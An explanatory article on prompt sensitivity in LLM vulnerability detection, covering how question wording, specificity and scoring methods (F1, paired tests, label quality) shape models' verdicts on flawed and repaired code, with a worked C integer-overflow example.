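# Prompt sensitivity in LLM code analysis: how the wording and similarity of questions shape the answers

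## What is asked of the model and how its answers are scored

Prompt sensitivity is how much a large language model's answers change when the prompt changes but the code stays the same. Large language models (LLMs) are programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue the text they receive. Many programmers and security teams now ask them whether source code has a security flaw, and the answer depends partly on how the question is asked.

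Take a short C function that reads a table of records from a file:

```c
unsigned char *read_records(FILE *in, uint32_t count)
{
    uint32_t size = count * 16u;        /* 16 bytes per record */
    unsigned char *table = malloc(size);
    if (table == NULL)
        return NULL;
    for (uint32_t i = 0; i < count; i++)
        fread(table + 16 * (size_t)i, 1, 16, in);
    return table;
}
```

The function multiplies `count` by 16, stores the result in `size`, reserves that much memory and fills it record by record. But `size` is a 32-bit number and cannot hold anything above 4,294,967,295. If `count` is 268,435,457, the product is 4,294,967,312, which wraps around to 16. The function then reserves room for only one record and writes the rest past the end of that memory.

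That is an integer overflow (a result too large for its type, so a wrong and often tiny number is stored instead) followed by a buffer overflow (a write beyond the memory the program reserved). Each type of flaw has a number in the Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, a public list maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The entry for integer overflow, MITRE's *CWE-190*, includes nearly the same code as an example, along with a real case from the remote-login program OpenSSH 3.3, in which the memory requested for 1,073,741,824 four-byte items was calculated as zero bytes. Writing outside a buffer falls under CWE-119, and an integer overflow that leads to a buffer overflow has its own entry, MITRE's *CWE-680*. The same bad line therefore fits three CWE numbers, which matters when a model is scored on naming the right one.

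For this function, the right answers to "Is there a problem?", "Is there an overflow?" and "Is this code safe?" are yes, yes and no. A programmer could fix the overflow by adding a line above the multiplication that rejects any count greater than `UINT32_MAX / 16`. The function would still not check what `fread` returns, so a file that ends early would leave part of the table uninitialized. After the fix, the right answer to "Is there an overflow?" is no, the answer to "Is there a problem?" is still yes, and the answer to "Is this code safe?" depends on what the reader takes "safe" to mean.

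### From prompt to verdict

A prompt usually contains an instruction, some surrounding text (a role for the model, a description of the project, perhaps worked examples), the code, and a request for a certain form of answer. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) told each model that it was a security vulnerability analyst, asked whether the function contained a memory-safety or security vulnerability, and required it to give one of two fixed verdicts on the first line, then a short justification. In *PromptAudit*, Camarato, Hmaiti and colleagues (2026) kept the parts of the prompt separate in software so that they could change the instruction while the code and the answer format stayed the same.

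Models reply in free text, so researchers have to extract a verdict from each reply. Camarato and colleagues did this with a parser, a small program that searches for the answer, at three levels of strictness. The strict parser accepts only the word SAFE or VULNERABLE on the agreed line. If that fails, the structured parser searches for phrases such as "Final answer: SAFE", and the full parser then looks for words like "exploitable" or "secure" anywhere in the reply, with some allowance for negations. A reply with no verdict, or with contradictory ones, is counted as UNKNOWN, an abstention. The parser must also take the question into account, because a bare "yes" means "vulnerable" after "Is there a problem?" but "safe" after "Is this code safe?"

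Formatting problems can look like poor judgement by the model. Cichoń and Dmitruk's parser missed Ministral-3-8B's verdict on 14.1% of functions because the model put it in bold type. When they capped GPT-5.2's output at 1,024 tokens (word fragments), 19.3% of its replies had no verdict line, but every reply had one when the cap was 32,768. A second language model used to read the replies can also make mistakes. Grok 4.3, in that role, returned "not vulnerable" for all 86 empty replies. Across 68 models, the choice between parser and model reader hardly changed the typical score, so the problem is limited to particular models and formats. It is still worth ruling out before attributing errors to the wording of a question.

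### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose a model judges 100 flawed functions and 100 sound ones, with these invented results:

| | Verdict "vulnerable" | Verdict "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed functions | 70 | 30 |
| Sound functions | 40 | 60 |

Recall is the share of flawed functions that the model flags, here 70 out of 100, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of sound functions that it flags, here 40%. Precision is the share of flagged functions that are flawed, here 70 out of 110, or 64%. Abstentions need a separate rule. Camarato and colleagues count an abstention on flawed code as a miss, which lowers recall, because they consider code without a verdict unreviewed.

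Precision depends heavily on how much of the code is flawed. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, built PrimeVul, a dataset of 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 benign ones. On this dataset, a model with the same 70% recall and 40% false positive rate would have a precision of about 5%, so a reviewer would check about twenty alarms for each real flaw. Precision measured on a test set where half the functions are vulnerable is therefore a poor guide to the alarms a team would see on its own code.

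### The paired test

Ding and colleagues also introduced a stricter scoring method, the paired test. The model answers the same question about a flawed function and, separately, about its repaired version, and earns credit only if it flags the flawed version and clears the repaired one. The two versions are often nearly identical, and for `read_records` they would differ by one check.

The paired test is strict because a detector that flags everything can still get a respectable F1 score, a common average of precision and recall. On balanced pairs, such a detector makes one correct flag and one false flag per pair, so its precision is 50%, its recall is 100%, and its F1 score is 0.67. It scores zero on the paired test. Real models come close to flagging everything. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), LLaMA 4 under a neutral prompt flagged 91.26% of the flawed C and C++ functions and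 90.80% of the sound ones, for a precision of 50.13%.

Each pair contains a flawed function and a sound one, and a model can label both correctly, flag both, clear both, or label both incorrectly. Random guessing would get both right in a quarter of pairs and both wrong in another quarter, so Cichoń and Dmitruk subtract the second share from the first, which gives such guessing an expected score of zero. On 1,000 pairs, GPT-5.2 flagged both functions 81.9% of the time and labeled both correctly only 11.1% of the time, yet it had the highest F1 of the seven models they queried through an API. Claude Opus 4.8 labeled both correctly in 17.7% of pairs and Grok 4.3 in 25.4%. High F1 here came mostly from a low threshold for answering "vulnerable" and only slightly from discrimination, the ability to tell flawed code from sound code. Cichoń and Dmitruk used a single prompt throughout, so their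 results cannot show how much a different wording would have changed these figures.

### Where the labels come from

All these scores assume that someone knows which functions are vulnerable. In most large datasets, the labels come from repair commits, which are recorded code changes that fixed known vulnerabilities. The dataset's builders take every function that a commit changed and label the old version "vulnerable" and the new version "safe".

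Labelling every function edited in a security fix as "vulnerable" takes little effort but is often wrong. A programmer who fixes an overflow may add a size parameter to one function, which forces an edit in every function that calls it, and may also tidy some spacing. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, examined 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three popular datasets and found that only 39, 47 and 65 of them contained a vulnerability. The count of 47 was for Devign, where Ding and colleagues had found 24% in a sample of 50. Experts evidently differ on the exact share, but in both Devign samples more than half of the labels were wrong. PrimeVul's own labelling rules did far better, with 86% and 92% correct in the same kind of check.

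Even a correct label may depend on information outside the code the model is given. If every caller of `read_records` rejects counts above 1,000, the multiplication cannot overflow in that program, but the function's own code doesn't show this. Risse and colleagues found that all 151 of their truly vulnerable functions needed such outside information. They also tried to invent plausible settings in which 90 functions labeled "secure" would be vulnerable, and succeeded for 82. For a function shown alone, "it depends on the caller" is often the best possible answer, but a two-way verdict doesn't allow it.

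Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, describe a real case, CVE-2017-7875 (a CVE number identifies one reported vulnerability in one product). The flawed function stored a length in a 16-bit variable, which overflowed on messages longer than 64 kilobytes, and the repair widened the variable. GPT-4o still flagged the repaired version, reasoning that the function's memory-allocating helper might fail and return nothing. The helper actually ends the program on failure, but its code was not in the prompt, so the concern was reasonable. GPT-4o also called the flawed version vulnerable, but pointed to a harmless line instead of the overflow. Ordinary scoring counts this second answer as correct because the verdict is right, even though the explanation is wrong, and gives no credit for the reasonable concern in the first.

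When Li and colleagues supplied the called functions and type declarations, their best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 67% accuracy. The added context was probably not the only reason, because the prompts also marked the statements relevant to the known flaw, and alarms about anything else could go unpenalized.

Repaired code can have other real flaws, too. A model that flags the repaired `read_records` because of the unchecked `fread` is right about the code, but its answer counts as a false positive under the dataset's label. Camarato and colleagues argue that such label errors affect all prompts equally and so are unlikely to explain the differences between them. That seems fair for their own experiment, in which each prompt asked the same safe-or-vulnerable question. The argument is weaker when one prompt asks about any problem and another only about overflows, because only the general question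 gives the model a reason to report the `fread`.

### Why an answer changes

A model can call `read_records` vulnerable on one run and safe on the next, even with an identical prompt, because it normally picks each word by a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls how likely the draw is to pick less probable words. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore asked about every function three times and took the majority verdict. They estimated that with a single reply per function, the share of correct pairs in a 200-pair test would vary with a standard deviation of up to 0.022, and they treat a gap of 0.03 between two models as noise. Comparing two wordings on a handful of functions, with one reply each, mostly measures this noise.

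"Is there an overflow?" and "Does this function contain an overflow?" mean the same thing, so they have the same correct answer for any function. If a model's verdicts differ more between the two wordings than between repeated runs of one wording, the model is reacting to the phrasing, and one of the two answers must be wrong.

Changing what a prompt asks can change the correct answer. For the repaired `read_records`, "yes" to "Is there a problem?" and "no" to "Is there an overflow?" are both correct. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports a better overall detection rate with prompts that named a type of vulnerability than with open-ended ones, and suggests that naming the type leaves the model with less to search for. If so, the models were doing a different and easier task, and the gap is weak evidence that they are sensitive to wording.

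### What models could find in 2026

The low paired scores contrast with what the strongest models did in the same year. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (April 2026) announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, nearly all without human steering. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and lay on a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In a later update, Anthropic reported 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had by then checked 1,752 of those that the model rated high or critical and found that 90.6% were real.

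That percentage measures precision, and only for the findings that the model itself rated most serious. Recall is unknown because nobody has a list of the flaws still in the code. Some evidence suggests that a single model misses many flaws. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test by the company Echo in which Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 searched the same three open-source projects. After Echo removed repeats and false alarms, their 446 findings came down to 121 distinct potential issues. Only one appeared in all three models' results, and 100 appeared in only one model's results. Some of this difference may be due to chance variation between runs. Sorting the findings also still takes a lot of work. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft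 reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

The difference from the paired tests comes partly from the models and partly from the task. Mythos Preview worked through whole projects and could try to exploit the flaws it suspected, while the models in a paired test only judge a single function. Many of the controlled experiments on wording also use far weaker models. Camarato and colleagues tested five open models of about seven billion parameters or fewer, and the strongest model in the 2024 PrimeVul experiments was GPT-4. The error rates are for those models on isolated snippets, and a current model with access to the whole repository may do much better.

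## General questions and named flaws: "Is there a problem?" and "Is there an overflow?"

A general question such as "Is there a problem?" covers every kind of flaw the code could have, while a named question such as "Is there an overflow?" covers only one. The two can therefore have different correct answers, as with the repaired `read_records`, even though they look like a loose and a precise wording of the same request.

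### How the two answers limit each other

*MulVul* (2026), which describes a flaw detector built from several language-model agents, uses one label for sound code and one for each type of flaw. Code is vulnerable when at least one type of flaw applies. The general question therefore covers all the types, and the named question covers one of them.

Answering "yes" to a named question therefore requires answering "yes" to the general one, because if `read_records` has an overflow, it has a problem. Likewise, answering "no" to the general question requires answering "no" to every named one. But answering "no" to a named question doesn't rule out other types of flaw, since a function without an overflow can still leak a password.

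A model contradicts itself only when it says that a function has an overflow but no problem. At least one of those answers is wrong, and somebody has to read the code to find out which. Totals can also show a minimum number of contradictions. If a model answers "yes" to the overflow question for 60 functions and "yes" to the problem question for only 45 of the same functions, it has contradicted itself on at least 15 of them.

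A yes to "Is there an overflow?" implies a yes to "Is there a problem?" only if the overflow counts as a flaw. Unsigned integers in C wrap around by definition, and many hash functions rely on this, so a model can truthfully answer that a hash function overflows and has no problem. Asking about "an integer overflow that makes the program misbehave" excludes such cases. The general question also needs precise wording, because "problem" can include slow loops and confusing names as well as security flaws.

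A flaw can also fit several types. The one in `read_records`, for example, fits three CWE numbers. A model can therefore name a different type from the one in the dataset and still be right.

### The example function under different questions

"Overflow" has at least three meanings. It can be an integer overflow or a buffer overflow, and the buffer can lie on the heap (memory that the program requests with calls like `malloc`) or on the stack (memory for a function's local variables). And "stack overflow" often means that a program has run out of stack, usually because a function calls itself too many times. The correct answers for `read_records` are:

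| Question | Original function | After the added check |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a problem? | Yes | Yes, the unchecked `fread` |
| Is there an integer overflow? | Yes | No |
| Is there a buffer overflow? | Yes, on the heap | No |
| Is there a stack buffer overflow? | No | No |
| Is there a use-after-free? | No | No |

A use-after-free is the use of memory that the program has already released. If a reviewer suspects one here and asks only about that, the correct answer is "no", and the overflow stays in the program if the review stops there. A model might instead answer "yes" and describe the overflow. That would help a human reader, but a parser would record a false positive for use-after-free. A prompt that names a flaw should therefore let the model report other flaws, or a "no" should be recorded as "no use-after-free" and never as "safe".

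### From a whole file to a described mechanism

A prompt can become more specific by showing less code or by describing the flaw more closely. The table lists prompts from least to most specific.

| Prompt | What it gives away | What is left to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file, any flaw | The file | The place, the type and the mechanism |
| One function, any flaw | The place | The type and the mechanism |
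| One function, a list of types | The place and a shortlist of types | Which type, if any, and the mechanism |
| One function, one named type | The place and the suspected type | Whether the flaw is there and how it works |
| One function, a described mechanism | Nearly everything | Whether the description is true of this code |

Published prompts often mix these steps. The plain prompt in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) asks for security vulnerabilities in source code without naming a type. The longer one adds a table of about 27 flaw categories, an attacker's role, a severity scale and advice on false positives, so any of these could explain a difference in results. *Antares* (2026) names one CWE and has the model search a whole codebase with up to 15 terminal commands. Its prompt warns that the code may already be patched and provides a separate way to report that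 no flaw is present. *Representation Matters* (2026) names both the CWE and the operations to inspect, such as arithmetic for an integer overflow, so its prompt falls between naming a type and describing a mechanism.

A model can still miss a flaw when it is given the right file. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave three models the files that contained six flaws publicly linked to Claude Mythos Preview. The prompt listed broad families of error, such as memory safety and stale state, but did not identify the flaw. With three attempts per flaw, GPT-5.5 found the target in 5 of its 18 attempts and Kimi K2 in none. The model labelled Claude Opus 4.7 found it once, but the identifier listed in the paper belongs to the much older Claude Opus 4.

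In most of the failures, the model settled early on another plausible flaw in the same file. This is a weakness of the general question, since any real flaw is a correct answer to it. David and Gervais counted only the target flaw as correct, so some of the answers scored as failures may have identified real flaws. They also included no files without flaws, so they could not measure false alarms.

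### Semgrep's test: the same flaws in a file and in a function

*Needles and haystacks* (2026), from Semgrep, which sells a code scanner, reports an April test of five models on two flaws that Anthropic had publicized with Mythos Preview. Semgrep ran each model eight times on the whole file and eight times on the flawed function alone. The prompt amounted to "find the vulnerability in this file", which presupposes that there is one.

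The FreeBSD flaw is a stack buffer overflow. A function copies a login credential into a 128-byte buffer, and the sender of the network message controls the credential's length. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw is in code that handles TCP acknowledgments and never checks the start of a reported range against a lower bound. A carefully chosen start makes the comparison of two sequence numbers overflow, and the program then deletes its whole list of missing ranges and writes through a null pointer. Both functions should therefore get a "yes" to "Is there an overflow?", but only the FreeBSD function should get a "yes" to "Is there a buffer overflow?"

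Semgrep split the OpenBSD flaw into three parts, apparently the missing bound, the wraparound and the null pointer. For FreeBSD, it looked for the mechanism (a rounding step that gets around a length check) and the exact limit or size of the overflow. In the table, "secondary" means the model named the right function but put another flaw first, and "missed" means it reported something else. The table follows Semgrep's run-by-run record, which doesn't always match its totals for the isolated functions.

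| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function alone | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 missed | 1 with all three parts, 7 with two | 7 secondary, 1 missed | 8 with mechanism |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 secondary, 6 missed | 7 with two parts, 1 with one | 2 with mechanism, 6 missed | 8 with mechanism |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 missed, 1 empty | 8 missed | 8 missed | 8 without mechanism |
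| DeepSeek R1 | 1 secondary, 5 missed, 2 empty | 2 with all three parts, 4 with two, 2 with one | 5 missed, 3 empty | 3 with mechanism, 1 without, 1 other flaw, 3 empty |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1 with two parts, 7 secondary | 1 with all three parts, 7 with two | 1 secondary, 7 missed | 6 with mechanism, 1 without, 1 empty |

When the prompt contained the whole file, the right function was the main finding in 1 of 40 runs for OpenBSD and 2 of 40 for FreeBSD. When it contained only that function, the answers described at least two parts of the OpenBSD flaw in 29 of 40 runs and explained the FreeBSD mechanism in 25 of 40. The question hardly changed between the two conditions, so most of this difference comes from revealing the flaw's location.

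Semgrep's headline claim is that no model found either flaw without extremely revealing hints. Its own counts for the isolated functions are more favorable to the models, particularly on FreeBSD, where two models explained the mechanism every time and lost full marks only over the exact figures. However, some of the scoring was by keyword, and one DeepSeek answer got credit for all three OpenBSD parts even though it concluded that the code was safe. Because Semgrep tested no repaired functions, a model that always reports a length error would also have done well on FreeBSD.

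### AISLE's test: hints, and the repaired function

Some days earlier, Fort had reported much better results with smaller and cheaper models in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort founded AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws. AISLE gave each model the flawed function alone, in a single request without tools. For FreeBSD, it also told the models that the function handles data from the network and that the credential's length comes from the packet. All eight models found the overflow, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

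The OpenBSD function separated them. GPT-OSS-120b recovered the whole chain and Kimi K2 most of it, while Qwen3 32B called the code robust.

After Fort published these results, a reader gave the repaired FreeBSD function to one of the models, which still reported a vulnerability. AISLE then ran six models three times on each version. All 18 runs on the flawed function flagged it, but only 6 of the 18 on the repaired function cleared it. Only GPT-OSS-120b cleared it all three times, and the other five models could not be relied on to recognize the fix. Qwen3 32B cleared it twice, Codestral once, and GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 never did. The usual argument for the false alarms was that a negative length could pass the new check, but the length is unsigned and so cannot be negative.

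Semgrep objected that AISLE had told the models how the flaws worked, which made finding them easy. Fort acknowledges that the prompts often contained hints, such as advice to consider wraparound, and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would manage in an unaided scan. The wraparound hint supplied the part that models most often missed. In Semgrep's runs on the isolated OpenBSD function, which had no such hint, 32 of 40 answers mentioned the missing bound and 29 the null pointer, but only 4 the wraparound. Even with the hint, most of AISLE's eight models failed to work out the consequence, and DeepSeek R1 considered the wraparound and dismissed it.

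Each company drew a conclusion that suits what it sells. Semgrep recommends a rule-based filter that selects suspicious code for a model to review, and Fort argues that the system around the model matters more than the model. Both published material that others can check, and their results agree on the main point, which is that these models did far better when told where to look. In a real search, finding the right function among thousands is a large part of the work.

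### General prompts against type-specific ones

Naming only the type of flaw is a weaker hint than AISLE's, and it is the hint researchers have most often compared with a general question. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Detecting Security Vulnerabilities* (Khare, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) tested both prompts on 16 models and 5,000 code samples. The general prompt asked whether the code was "prone to any security vulnerability", and the named prompt replaced the last three words with a single CWE. The models did better with the named prompt, but the general prompt set a harder task because it also required them to work out which CWE applied.

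Ceka, Valecha and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis*, used the stricter paired test. Their basic prompt asked whether the code was vulnerable or non-vulnerable. Other prompts added the name of the CWE, instructions for recognizing it, or worked examples. The best combination of model and prompt for each type gave these shares of pairs with both verdicts right:

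| Flaw type | Basic prompt | Best type-specific prompt | What the best prompt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS command injection | 49.1% | 60.4% | Instructions written by GPT-4 |
| Integer overflow | 28.9% | 37.7% | MITRE's description and worked example |
| Null pointer dereference | 20.8% | 32.4% | Only the name of the CWE |
| Use-after-free | 14.3% | 26.2% | Instructions drawn from real examples |

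The gains are probably smaller than they look. Ceka and colleagues picked each winner from several prompts and three models after seeing the scores, and the integer overflow set had only 38 pairs, so the gain there is about three pairs. The labels also favor the named question, because a model answering the general one may report other real flaws in a repaired function and be marked wrong on the pair. Still, the type-specific instructions beat the basic prompt on average across models and types, so a modest real benefit is likely.

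A type-specific prompt is less useful if the model misreads the check that makes the code safe. Ceka and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, when asked about integer overflows, often flagged safe memory allocation functions such as `calloc`. Such a model might flag `read_records` even after a sensible repair that replaced the multiplication and `malloc` with `calloc(count, 16)`.

*To Err is Machine* (Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) had found the same weakness in older models. In 80 of the 159 answers that discussed a bounds check or a null check, the model misunderstood the check. The study tested 14 models with seven ways of prompting, some of which added knowledge about the flaws, and no model scored more than five percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing.

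One example from Steenhoek and colleagues resembles the repaired `read_records`. The function rejects any table dimension above 32,766, adds one to each of two dimensions, multiplies the results by each other and by the size of a pointer, and requests that many bytes of memory. GPT-4 noticed the check but warned that the product could still overflow. Steenhoek and colleagues count this as a false alarm because they calculated that the largest product fits in 32 bits. It just fits with four-byte pointers, at 4,294,705,156, but their calculation uses eight-byte pointers, which give 8,589,410,312, about twice the limit. GPT-4's warning was therefore right if the helper that allocates the memory accepts only a 32-bit size, but the function doesn't show whether it does. Even when a question names one flaw, the answer can depend on the machine and on code outside the prompt.

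Asking a model to choose the type of flaw is different from asking it to confirm one. *Exploring Automated Vulnerability Identification in JavaScript Code Using Large Language Models* (Kaushik, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) tested older models on snippets that each contained one of five CWEs. GPT-4o mini picked the right one 34% of the time. When asked whether a snippet contained SQL injection, yes or no, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash were right 82–84% of the time. These results aren't directly comparable, because guessing scores 20% on a five-way choice and 50% on a balanced yes-or-no question. Some of the wrong choices were also defensible, because one of the five options was "injection" in general, which includes three of the others.

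Newer models show a similar but uneven benefit when they analyze whole applications. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* compared "Find vuln." with prompts that asked for the OWASP Top 10, a well-known list of web security risks, and with prompts that named the correct vulnerability type. Of the five prompts, a short one that named the correct type worked best for three of the six models. MiniMax M2.5 did best with a short prompt about the Top 10 and worst with a long one that named the type.

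The general prompts also tended to produce longer reports, with up to 48 findings. Nobody checked most of those findings, so the shorter reports may have had fewer false alarms or left out real flaws of other types.

One flaw in that experiment went undetected in all 90 runs, including 36 in which the prompt named the correct type. The flaw was cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run a script in a visitor's browser. The models that reached the right line saw that the program had cleaned the input and stopped checking, but a later step undid the cleaning. Naming the type could not help these models, because they had already considered cross-site scripting and wrongly ruled it out.

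### When another tool has named the flaw

Static analysis tools check source code against fixed rules without running it. Each warning names a type of flaw and its location, so a model that sorts real warnings from false ones is answering a specific question about a named flaw.

*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2025) compared two prompts for judging warnings from the tool CodeQL. The plain prompt contained the warning and some nearby code. The fuller one added the path that the suspicious data takes through the program, 10 to 20 rules for the particular CWE, and a checklist. On 58 warnings from real projects, the fuller prompt raised GPT-5's F1 score for recognizing false alarms from 0.621 to 0.955. Nine of the ten models improved, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 0.615 to 0.372. The additions were tested only together, so the effect of the CWE rules alone is unknown. The sample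 was also narrow, since 29 of its 35 false alarms came from two projects.

Models with similar F1 scores can make very different mistakes. GPT-5's figures imply that it dismissed 32 of the 35 false alarms and none of the 23 real flaws. GPT-OSS-20b, with an F1 score of 0.904, dismissed 33 false alarms but also 5 real flaws.

Dismissing a warning is a stronger claim than confirming one, because "yes" requires only one input that triggers the flaw, while "no" means that no possible input does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tested language models on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. Every model dismissed some of the real bugs when it made the final decision. The paper's own system had the models gather the relevant code and left the decision to a static analyzer that can prove an error impossible. This system dismissed 48.8% to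 63.8% of the false alarms, depending on the model, and none of the real bugs. It is therefore reasonable to use a model's "no" to decide which warnings to read last, but it is a poor reason to delete one.

### The cost of asking about everything

If naming the right type of flaw helps, a user could go through a long list of types, with one prompt for each. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* suggests doing this with the most common and dangerous types. However, every extra question adds another chance of a false alarm.

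A model might be asked 25 questions about a sound function, where each names a different flaw and has a false positive rate of 5%. If the answers are independent, the chance that all 25 are correctly "no" is 0.95²⁵, or about 0.28, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 72%. In 1,000 sound functions, about 720 would have at least one false alarm, and there would be about 1,250 false alarms in total. A single general question with a false positive rate of 40% would wrongly flag about 400 functions. To keep the chance of any false alarm on a sound function at 5%, each of the 25 questions would need a false positive rate of about 0.2%.

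Real answers are correlated. One odd-looking line may cause false alarms on the questions about integer overflows, buffer overflows and bad input, so the false alarms fall on fewer functions, with several on each. If all 25 questions gave false alarms on the same functions, only 5% of sound functions would have any.

The false-alarm rate also varies by type of flaw. *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) broke down the results of a small model, Qwen3-8B, by flaw type. The model flagged 99% of the sound cases for SQL injection and all of those for OS command injection. For insecure cookies it flagged no sound cases, but it also missed 92% of the flawed ones. If its answers to named questions followed the same pattern, the command injection question alone would raise a false alarm on every sound function, and the cookie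 question would flag almost nothing. Each question is worth trying on a few functions with known answers before it is added to a list.

### Which question to ask, and in what order

When nobody suspects a particular flaw in the code, the general question should come first and cover one function or a small group of functions at a time. It should ask for the type and line of every flaw found, because a model asked for one flaw may stop at the first plausible candidate. It should also say that "none" is an acceptable answer.

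Questions that name a flaw come next, limited to flaws the code could have. `read_records` multiplies a number from outside, allocates memory and fills it in a loop, so integer overflows, buffer overflows and uninitialized memory are each worth a question. It doesn't use a database, so there is no need to ask about SQL injection. This keeps the list at three or four questions instead of 25. They belong in a new conversation, where earlier answers cannot influence the new ones.

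A question about a flaw's mechanism is best used to check a particular finding. The question "Can `count * 16` exceed the largest 32-bit number before the call to `malloc`?" describes the whole flaw, so a "yes" is no evidence that the model could have found it unaided. But the claim is narrow enough to test by running the function with a count of 268,435,457.

When there is already a warning, a bug report or a recent fix, the named question comes first instead, because it addresses the known concern. The general question follows because the named one cannot reveal other problems.

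## Synonyms, sentence form and asking whether the code is safe

A user can word the same question in several ways. "Can a large count overflow `size`?" can become "Can `size` be overflowed by a large count?" (active to passive), "Is an overflow of `size` possible?" (verb to noun) or "Check whether a large count can overflow `size`" (question to command). All four have the same correct answer for `read_records`.

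Synonyms need more care. "Flaw" and "weakness" are close enough for most purposes, but "bug" includes faults that no attacker could use. "Could this code be vulnerable?" is also easier to answer "yes" to than "Is this code vulnerable?", because a cautious reader can say that almost any code could be.

### Forty prompts for 154 methods

In *Beyond prompting*, Hinrichs, Iannone and Scandariato (2025) tested reworded prompts on 154 Java methods (functions), 77 vulnerable and 77 repaired. They used only security fixes that changed a single method, which avoids labelling every method changed in a larger fix as vulnerable.

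They began with "Do vulnerabilities exist in the following code?" and wrote nine variants. They list changes to synonyms, word forms, voice and word order, as well as turning questions into commands, but none of the ten prompts is in the passive, so the study doesn't test voice. One variant asks whether the code "could" be vulnerable, which is a slightly different question. They also wrote an inverted version of each of the ten prompts, which asks whether the code is free of vulnerabilities.

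The models received each of the twenty wordings in a direct form and a step-by-step form, for 40 prompts in total. The step-by-step form added "Let's think step by step" and then a follow-up, "Therefore, the number of vulnerabilities is". The follow-up stayed the same for the inverted prompts, so only half of their step-by-step form was inverted.

GPT-3.5 and the smallest Llama-2, with seven billion parameters, answered every combination ten times, for a total of 123,200 responses. Both are old models, from 2023 or earlier. One of the researchers spent 350 hours reading the responses with a tool that recognized repeated text. An answer that the code "might" be vulnerable counted as "vulnerable", and an answer without a verdict counted as unclear.

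### A ten-point shift in F1

Hinrichs and colleagues scored each prompt by F1. Its formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In counts, this equals 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of flawed methods flagged, FP the number of repaired methods flagged and FN the number of flawed methods cleared. Repaired methods that the model correctly clears don't appear in the formula. These are GPT-3.5's results for two direct wordings that mean the same thing:

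| | "Do vulnerabilities exist in the following code?" | "Does the code below contain vulnerabilities?" |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed methods flagged | 72 | 45 |
| Repaired methods flagged | 66 | 40 |
| Flawed methods cleared | 1 | 26 |
| Repaired methods cleared | 7 | 31 |
| Unclear answers | 8 | 12 |
| Precision | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Recall | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| F1 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

This is the ten-point shift that Hinrichs and colleagues report for rewording. But with either wording, GPT-3.5 was right on 54% of the methods it gave a verdict on. The first wording made it flag far more code, both flawed and repaired, which raised its F1 score. GPT-3.5's best direct prompt scored barely above 0.67, the F1 score for flagging everything.

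The full ranges, with the average share of unclear answers, were:

| Model and form | F1, asked for flaws | F1, asked for their absence | Unclear answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, direct | 0.58–0.68 | 0.58–0.66 | 5% |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 0.56–0.66 | 0.53–0.67 | 4% |
| Llama-2, direct | 0.61–0.67 | 0.53–0.69 | 26% |
| Llama-2, step by step | 0.35–0.72 | 0.46–0.62 | 68% |

The paper's own summary gives 62% for the last figure, but its row-by-row counts average 68%.

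Llama-2's lowest and highest F1 scores are weak evidence because F1 here excludes unclear answers. The lowest, 0.35, is based on 50 methods, and the highest, 0.72, on 39. Its best score for a direct prompt was 0.69, with the clumsy wording "Evaluate the code below for the freedom of vulnerabilities", but it gave no verdict on 135 of the 154 methods. That score would be 0.19 under Camarato and colleagues' rule, which counts an abstention on flawed code as a miss.

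GPT-3.5's unclear answers were often reasonable. The model gave 40 of them across its three best direct and three best step-by-step prompts, and 31 were requests for more context, such as the code of a method that the snippet called.

Repeating a prompt ten times and taking the majority verdict changed nothing for Llama-2, which gave identical answers each time on most methods. GPT-3.5's F1 changed by up to 0.07, even at temperature zero, but by only about 0.01 on average. The paper prints the same scores in its tables of first answers and majority verdicts, so it is unclear whether F1 rose or fell. The paper's advice to use majority voting is sensible for other reasons, but these figures hardly support it. With this much variation, a gap of two or three points between wordings could be chance, but the two wordings above differ by at least eight points under either way of counting.

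Hinrichs and colleagues also varied the follow-up in the step-by-step form. After "Evaluate the code below for potential vulnerabilities", GPT-3.5 flagged 98 methods whether the follow-up was the question "Is the code vulnerable?" or the command "Tell me if the code is vulnerable." When the follow-up was "Can you find a vulnerability?", it flagged 144 methods, 72 flawed and 72 repaired, and its F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.66.

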